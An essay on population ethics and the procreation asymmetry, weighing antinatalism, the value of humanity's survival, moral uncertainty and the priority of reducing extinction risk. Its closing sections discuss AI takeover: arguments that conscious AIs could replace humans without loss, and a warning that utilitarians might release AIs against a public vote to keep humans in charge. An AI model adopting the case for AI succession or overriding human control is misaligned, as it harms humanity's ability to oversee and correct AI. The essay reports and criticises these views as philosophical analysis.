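In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar defends antinatalism by arguing that coming into existence is a harm even to happy people, so his argument, unlike Holtug's, doesn't depend on a minority being miserable. He compares the pains and pleasures of a life with their absence if the person had never existed.

| | She exists | She never exists |
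|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar claims that never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain, while existing has no advantage in pleasure, because the missing pleasure deprives nobody. He concludes that a life with any pain in it is worse than never existing, no matter how much pleasure it also contains. Since every life has some pain, he thinks it would be better "if there were no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". He defends his claim about absent pleasure partly on the grounds that it would explain the procreation asymmetry, and also why we feel sorry for suffering strangers abroad but don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

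Benatar favours extinction by dying out but opposes extinction by killing. In his view, people who already exist have an interest in going on, so a life that wasn't worth starting can still be worth continuing. He admits that the last generation would suffer, with nobody younger to support them, and considers whether a gradual fall in population could reduce the harm.

Benatar also argues, independently of the table, that our lives are much worse than we think. We remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, get used to our troubles, and judge our lives against those of other people, who have similar troubles. In surveys that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people around the world call themselves very happy or quite happy. Benatar would attribute much of that to these biases. They are a good reason to discount the figure, but showing that most lives are bad overall takes a further argument.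 If Benatar had one, he would hardly need the table, since even a totalist would want to end a future made up mostly of bad lives.

Mogensen argues that Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow from his table, even if the table is right. Benatar adds the pain, which is bad, to the pleasure, which is neutral, and infers that the whole is bad. This uses the decomposition principle again, now within one life. Suppose a woman might never exist, might live through two periods at welfare 1 each, or might live through the first at 5 and the second at -1. Benatar says that a life with no suffering is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. But the life at 5 and then -1 seems better than the life at 1 throughout. If it is, never existing can't be better than the life with some pain.

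Benatar could avoid this problem by denying that pain is ever worth undergoing for greater happiness at another time, but few people who have accepted the pain of training for a marathon would agree. Or he could say that pleasure makes up for pain when we compare two lives, but not when we compare a life with never existing. His ranking would then be circular: never existing is better than the mixed life, the mixed life is better than the mild one, and the mild one is no worse than never existing.

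Other critics reject the table itself. Ben Bradley thinks it is incoherent, because if pleasure is good and its absence is neutral, pleasure must be better than its absence. Benatar answers with an analogy about two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy can't recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off without it. But quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, whereas people want pleasure even when nothing is wrong with them.

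Elizabeth Harman objects that Benatar uses "good" in different senses in different cells of his table. If absent pain is good for the world, absent pleasure should be bad for the world. If "good" means good for the person, neither absence can be good or bad for someone who never exists. Benatar replies that we can judge the absence of pain by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure. To discount that interest, Benatar has to appeal to the fact that nobody exists to miss the pleasure. Like other defenders of the asymmetry, he then needs to explain why the absence of pain matters and the absence of pleasure doesn't.

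### Is unborn happiness what we would miss?

Holtug expected readers to recoil from the idea that extinction would be better, and many do. Knutsson, following Meacham, doubts that this reaction is evidence against the asymmetry. Holtug wanted to compare outcomes that differ only in welfare. But extinction would also end a species and its languages, traditions and accumulated knowledge, and readers may be unable to ignore this.

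Meacham suggests a cleaner case, in which a deity can create either of two worlds, both full of well-off people who will go on having descendants indefinitely. One world also contains two extra people, one arbitrarily happy and the other with a life just slightly too bad to be worth living. Under harm minimisation, the deity should create the world without them, and this result no longer bothers Meacham.

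In one of Knutsson's own cases, the last hundred people can either have no children or have ten more generations of happy descendants, who produce no great art and make no major discoveries. In another, humanity ends on the same date whether each generation has 100 people or 200. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström thought it made no great difference whether 10 or 100 completely happy generations followed us.

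Many people, including every totalist, will disagree with Bergström, so the cleaner cases don't settle whether the asymmetry is true. But these cases suggest that someone could accept the asymmetry and still think extinction would be a great loss, for some reason other than the happiness future people would have had.

### Living without successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects you to be dismayed, and not because you have weighed the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and genocide. He also thinks much of what you do would start to seem pointless. A cancer researcher may willingly work towards a cure that she knows will arrive only after her death, but she would have little reason to continue if everyone else were about to die too.

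Some of the dismay is about the early deaths of people you love. To exclude those deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans are infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but James's characters sink into apathy, and even music, food and sex lose their appeal. Scheffler thinks real people would react in broadly this way. If so, the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival, since we all know that everyone now alive will die and don't treat that as a catastrophe.

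Scheffler argues that robot carers wouldn't cheer the characters up, so they aren't only worried about growing old with nobody to look after them. He also doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would take it any better. But he admits that this is conjecture, and he expects friendship and relief from severe pain to keep their appeal. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, commenting on the lectures, thought many more things would keep theirs, since we value them for their own sake.

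This loss would probably be smaller if extinction were gradual and voluntary, because people who had agreed to be the last generation might find projects suited to their situation. But someone can choose to have no children while counting on others to have some, so extinction could result from free individual choices and still dismay the last generation.

A sudden, unforeseen extinction would leave people no time to feel dismay. But Scheffler suspects we think the value of our activities depends on whether people will actually live after us, since we wouldn't be satisfied with a drug that made us falsely believe they would. If we are right, cancer research would lose much of its point if extinction were coming, even if no researcher ever found out.

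Either way, the loss falls on people alive near the end, and perhaps on some earlier generations whose work they inherited. It could blight billions of lives, but it doesn't grow with the number of people who would have come later. Humanity will end some day, so preventing extinction now mostly postpones this loss to a later generation. A defender of greedy neutrality also has to worry that the addition of new lives can neutralize the good of postponing it.

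### Whom would extinction wrong?

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has applied this theory to extinction. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. She argues that only the last two count, because contractualists look for complaints that individuals could make on their own behalf, and neither people who are never born nor civilisation can make one.

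Whether extinction wrongs anyone therefore depends on how it comes about. Killing everyone would wrong billions of people, and so would sterilising them against their will. If everyone freely stopped having children and nobody despaired, no one would have a complaint. The kind of despair Scheffler describes might give the last generation a complaint, though it is unclear against whom, if each of them was entitled to stay childless. If an asteroid that nobody could have stopped killed everyone, no one would be wronged. So the account limits the wrong to what living people could object to, and leaves open whether a world without people is worse.

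Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that contractualism does not by itself exclude people who might never exist, and that anyone who excludes them needs a further reason. A successful defence of the happy-child half of the asymmetry would provide one, but Finneron-Burns's conclusion would then depend on the asymmetry and couldn't be used to support it.

### Humanity as something to preserve

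Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a reason to want humanity to survive that doesn't depend on anyone having a complaint. He argues that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, because of capacities such as language, moral thought, art and a sense of history. The fitting response to something with final value is to want it to last, which doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. Suppose the same trillions of happy people could live either all at once or spread over many ages. Total wellbeing is the same either way, so a totalist has no preference, but someone who cherishes humanity will prefer the longer history.

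Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that we can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. Frick's reason to preserve humanity must therefore include a reason to create people. This is consistent with the asymmetry, since the reason isn't that their lives would be good. However, it fits poorly with his complaint that totalists treat people as places where happiness occurs, because these people would be created to meet the needs of the species.

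She also asks what exactly we would be preserving. A virus that destroyed everyone's ability to reason would eliminate most of what Frick values, even though *Homo sapiens* would survive. If capacities such as reasoning are what matter, other kinds of beings might carry them on. Scheffler thinks a new species of persons could be some consolation for our disappearance, but doubts that it would seem as good to us as our own survival.

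Unlike a contractualist complaint, Frick's reason applies in full to a gradual, voluntary extinction, because the last generation's agreement doesn't make what disappears any less valuable. Frick deliberately takes no position on how large the loss would be. He can't calculate it from the number of future people, because he rejects the idea that their number is what counts. He also holds that humanity is worth preserving in a flourishing state, so the loss depends on what kind of future we would have had.

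Mogensen also warns that greedy neutrality may cancel out this value along with the others, and that it isn't obvious humanity deserves to be cherished. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable things must also consider the other species we are destroying. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as those in the five great mass extinctions.

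Parfit described people who would think even a peaceful extinction very bad, because they care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and believe the greatest achievements are still to come. But more achievement isn't always better. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine after *Apocalypse Now*. If we should judge humanity in a similar way, by its average level of achievement, a long and comfortable decline could make its history worse than an earlier end would.

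## How much priority would preventing extinction, including by AI, still have?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible for the eight billion people alive today, whether or not the asymmetry is true. How much priority preventing extinction should have depends on how large the risk is, what it costs to reduce it, and how confident we are that later lives don't count. It also depends on how the asymmetry applies to choices with uncertain outcomes, since we can't know how future lives will turn out when we choose a policy.

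### Lives that might turn out badly

Totalists evaluate gambles by maximising expected total welfare. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, shows why defenders of the asymmetry can't simply adopt this rule. Suppose we can create Eve, whose welfare will be 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and -1 in the very unlikely event that it lands on its edge. If we minimise expected harm, which is close to what the philosopher Michael McDermott proposed, we must not create her, because the 100 counts for nothing and the -1 counts against. The same rule would forbid almost everyone from having children.

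We might instead measure harm by each person's expected welfare, which Thomas takes to be Meacham's proposal. But if non-existence counts as zero, Eve seems to lose out whenever we don't create her, which brings us back to totalism. Averaging only over the cases where she exists doesn't work either, because it favours the certainty of her living at welfare -10 over a tiny chance of her living at -11.

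Thomas proposes three principles for treating two choices alike:

- It matters what chances each person faces, but not whether different people's good or bad luck coincides.
- In each possible state of the world, it matters how many people the choice affects in each way, but not who they are.
- Multiplying the number of people, while keeping the pattern of their interests the same, makes no difference.

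Together, these principles reduce any risky choice to a choice without risk or to a choice about a single person. Suppose one person in a group of 100,000 possible people would be miserable. The second principle lets us pick that person by lottery, so that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misery. The first lets us correlate these risks, so that either everyone is miserable or no one is. The third then lets us replace the group with one person. So we may create the group only if we may create a single child with a 1 in 100,000 chance of misery.

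Most people think we may have such a child. If they are right, Holtug's argument fails, and we aren't obliged to let humanity die out to spare a small miserable minority. An antinatalist could accept the equivalence and conclude that both choices are wrong.

### Saving the future or improving it

Thomas's principles leave two questions open. One is whether we may create happy people even if this makes existing people worse off. Suppose Adam could live alone at welfare level 10, or live at 9 alongside Eve and Cain, who would also be at 9. "Soft" versions of the asymmetry permit either outcome, while "hard" versions require us to choose the one where Adam lives alone. The other question, known as the non-identity problem, is whether we must create the happier person when choosing between two possible people. "Wide" versions require this, and "narrow" versions don't.

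Thomas then compares three policies. If we do nothing, the future will probably be great, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future, with as many people as the great one but lives that are on average barely worth living. The other two policies require the same sacrifice from present people, one to replace extinction with a great future and the other to replace the drab future with a great one.

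| Version | Do nothing | Remove extinction risk | Improve the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Wide, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Narrow, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |

Doing nothing is wrong on all four versions partly because Thomas assumes that the drab future contains many bad lives, whose expected misery exceeds the burden on present people. No version requires us to remove the extinction risk.

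That changes if reducing the risk benefits present people overall. Three of the versions then require us to reduce it, provided later lives are good on average, but the narrow, soft version may still only permit it. Suppose a cut in risk saves eight present people in expectation but also leads to a million miserable lives and a hundred billion happy ones. On Thomas's formula, the misery outweighs the eight lives saved. The happiness can cancel the remaining misery but can't count in favour of the cut, so the cut is permitted but not required.

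In a talk on the paper, Thomas concluded that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. People who reject the asymmetry can also put improving the future ahead of preventing extinction. Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that there is more to gain from making the future flourish than from ensuring survival. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best possible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 8% to 10% of the best possible, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%.

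### Uncertainty about the asymmetry

No defence of the asymmetry is strong enough to justify certainty. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) propose handling doubt about moral theories as we handle doubt about facts. We lock a bicycle even when the chance of theft is under 5%, because losing it would be much worse than the trouble of locking it. Similarly, they weight the value an option has under each theory by how likely we think that theory is to be true.

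Suppose we can either save a million people now or cut extinction risk by one in a billion, with 10^20 future lives at stake. As before, the cut is worth 10^11 lives under totalism and eight under the asymmetry. If *p* is our credence in totalism and the rest goes to the asymmetry, the cut is worth about *p* × 10^11 lives, which exceeds a million once *p* is above 1 in 100,000. Someone 99.99% sure of the asymmetry should therefore still choose the cut.

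Greaves and Ord argue that, across a wide range of theories, once enough future people are at stake, the expected-value ranking agrees with totalism or a closely related critical-level view, however low our credence in totalism. On critical-level views, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. If we divide our credence equally between thresholds of 0 and 10, adding someone has positive expected value only if their welfare is above 5. If the threshold is high enough, a large number of future people could count against survival.

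Large numbers can also favour theories that focus on suffering. Suppose one future life in 100,000 is miserable, and we split our credence between totalism and a view on which only those miserable lives count. The cut in extinction risk then adds a million miserable lives in expectation. If preventing one miserable life is as important as saving one present life, totalism needs a credence of about 1 in 50,000 to prevail, but it needs more than half if preventing one is as important as saving 100,000 present lives.

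One objection is that moral theories have no common unit of value. The obvious way to compare these two is to assume that saving a present person is worth the same on both. But we could instead scale them so that each has the same amount at stake in this choice, and then the cut has the higher expected value only if totalism is more likely than not. Some philosophers deny that any such comparison makes sense, and if they are right, there is no expected value to calculate.

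Another objection is that a theory we think almost certainly false shouldn't decide what we do. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would take their result as a reason to reject the method. They suggest giving very little credence to "hysterical" theories, which make everything a million times more important than usual. But this doesn't apply to totalism, which gives each life an ordinary value and has huge stakes because of the number of people involved.

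*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) shows that refusing to be swayed by huge stakes has its own problems. A theory may be reckless, risking very large gains for a tiny chance of something enormous. Or it may be timid, giving up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Otherwise, it must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

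The method also leaves out some of the views a defender of the asymmetry is most likely to hold. Greaves and Ord exclude theories whose rankings are incomplete or circular. They also compare only how good outcomes are, so their result doesn't apply to the asymmetry understood as a claim about what we have reason to do.

A simple alternative is to follow whichever theory we find most plausible. But someone with 10% credence in her favourite theory might then choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse. What the rule recommends also depends on whether we count two variants of a theory as one theory or two. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following the rule over a series of choices can leave us worse off in expected moral value according to every theory we take seriously. He finds the same problem in several other methods that avoid comparing units.

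*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) explores another option, dividing resources between theories in proportion to our credence in them. Someone with 1% credence in totalism would then give 1% of her donations to the cause it recommends. This prevents a theory from determining the whole allocation just because it assigns very large values to some outcomes, but it is harder to apply to choices we can't divide, such as whether to build a dangerous technology.

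### Preventing vast suffering

Some people think the worst thing about the future is how much suffering it might contain. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, two small research groups, study "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. AI could cause such suffering if rival systems made threats and carried them out, or if people ran enormous numbers of digital minds without caring how those minds felt. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat artificial minds that we see mainly as tools.

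Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has a reason to prioritize preventing vast future suffering, because on that view such suffering matters more than the happiness lost if future people never exist, which doesn't count at all. People who think that lost happiness matters can share this priority if they think suffering matters more, or that fewer people are working to prevent it. Preventing extinction may even make vast suffering more likely, because it allows futures in which that suffering could happen.

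Suffering-focused writers nevertheless generally reject causing extinction. Killing people violates their rights, and a failed attempt could leave the world more violent. An attempt would also discredit others who work to reduce suffering. Extinction by AI wouldn't reliably prevent suffering, because the AI could create new minds that suffer.

They also have practical reasons to cooperate. People with other aims control nearly all the world's resources, and most of them would also like to avoid futures full of torture. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* recommends caution about new technology because it could increase suffering, possibly indefinitely. But if altruists hold back too much, less careful groups may overtake them, so the paper favours agreements like those used in arms control over a race.

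### What present lives are worth

Under the asymmetry, the cut in extinction risk was worth only eight lives because the cut was one in a billion. A cut of one percentage point would save 80 million present people in expectation. So if we don't count future generations, whether extinction risk remains a priority depends heavily on whether we can make cuts of that size.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, thinks the risk to people alive today is probably enough to justify substantial spending. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

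How much to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, so Jones models someone who divides income between consumption and risk reduction. In his main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%.

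He finds that, even with no weight on future generations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases across a wide range of assumptions. For the United States, that is about $850 per person. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Nobody has good evidence on how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk, so the 1% figure is more convincing than the 15.8%.

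In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, including AI disasters. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, since it would have governments impose extreme burdens on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. In politics, they want longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis, with extra spending on the far future only if present people are willing to pay for it. A longtermist might reply that a government can give future people's interests some weight without letting them override all others.

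How much spending cost-benefit analysis can justify depends on the risk. The $20 billion asteroid system that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would save about 4,000 of eight billion people in expectation, at $5 million each. That is well worth paying if a government values a life at $10 million and counts everyone in the world. If the US government counted only Americans, the system would cost well over $100 million per life saved.

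### How long to wait for safer AI

Concern for present people can also be a reason to build dangerous technology sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would affect people who already exist. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them.

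Suppose people today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful AI launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk up to about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

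These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, a risk far below 97% can justify delay. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then in Bostrom's simplest model we should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, this means waiting about nine years. At that point, another year of research would save about as many people from AI as would die of other causes during that year.

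In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He leaves future generations out of the calculation, which he says doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause might move development to less careful countries, or become permanent. He also accepts that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones, and that effective anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait.

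One weakness of the simple model is that it overstates the current death rate. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% annual chance of dying, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is lower, about 62 million by his own figure of 170,000 a day, because most people alive today won't die for decades. With the actual rate, the formula implies waiting until the risk is about 6%, although the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

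It is also doubtful that anyone may impose such a gamble on people who would refuse it, even if it raises their life expectancy. The calculation also leaves out the other losses that Scheffler and Frick associate with extinction. A totalist would accept a much longer delay. About 620 million people would die during ten years of delay at current death rates, but with 10^20 future lives at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred billion would make up for those deaths.

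Jones and Bostrom both start from the value of present lives, and their conclusions are compatible. Spending more to reduce AI risk lowers our consumption, but it can also shorten the wait before launch, so that fewer people die in the meantime. If spending doubled the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 20%, the best time to launch in Bostrom's simple model would be after about seven years instead of nine, at a risk of 10% instead of 19%. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large AI risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

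### Would happy AIs be as good?

Totalists needn't care whether future welfare belongs to humans. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that an AI takeover differs from an asteroid strike because AIs could build a civilisation after us. If they were conscious and their lives went well, much of what a totalist values could survive human extinction. Barnett doubts that totalists should assume such a civilisation would contain less welfare than ours, since humans don't try to maximise total welfare either.

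Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns against this kind of reasoning in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). If AIs could turn resources into happiness much more efficiently than humans, maximising welfare would mean giving them nearly all resources. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies might therefore accept a risk of human extinction, for example by releasing AIs they trusted even though the public had voted to keep humans in charge. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

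Utilitarians can reply that nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious, or whether their lives would be good. A takeover could fill the universe with machines that feel nothing, or with suffering, and we couldn't undo it. Keeping humans alive and in control while we find out would take up very little of a long future. Sharing resources with humans would also take little from AIs. The essay itself describes a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom in which humans keep 0.01% of resources, which would still be an enormous amount in a civilisation that spanned galaxies.

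AI Frontiers answers that we may not be able to control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. This is a fair criticism of totalism as a theory, because under it enough happiness elsewhere can always outweigh our survival. Knutsson makes a similar point in reply to people who reject suffering-focused ethics because it might favour destroying the world. He argues that traditional utilitarianism could also favour killing everyone if happier beings would replace us. The essay has less evidence about what people at AI companies would do, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

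The asymmetry gives us no reason to create happy AIs, but only its hard versions forbid creating them at our expense. On Thomas's soft versions, it could be permissible to sacrifice everyone alive today to create enough happy AIs, unless rights or other considerations outside his theory rule this out.
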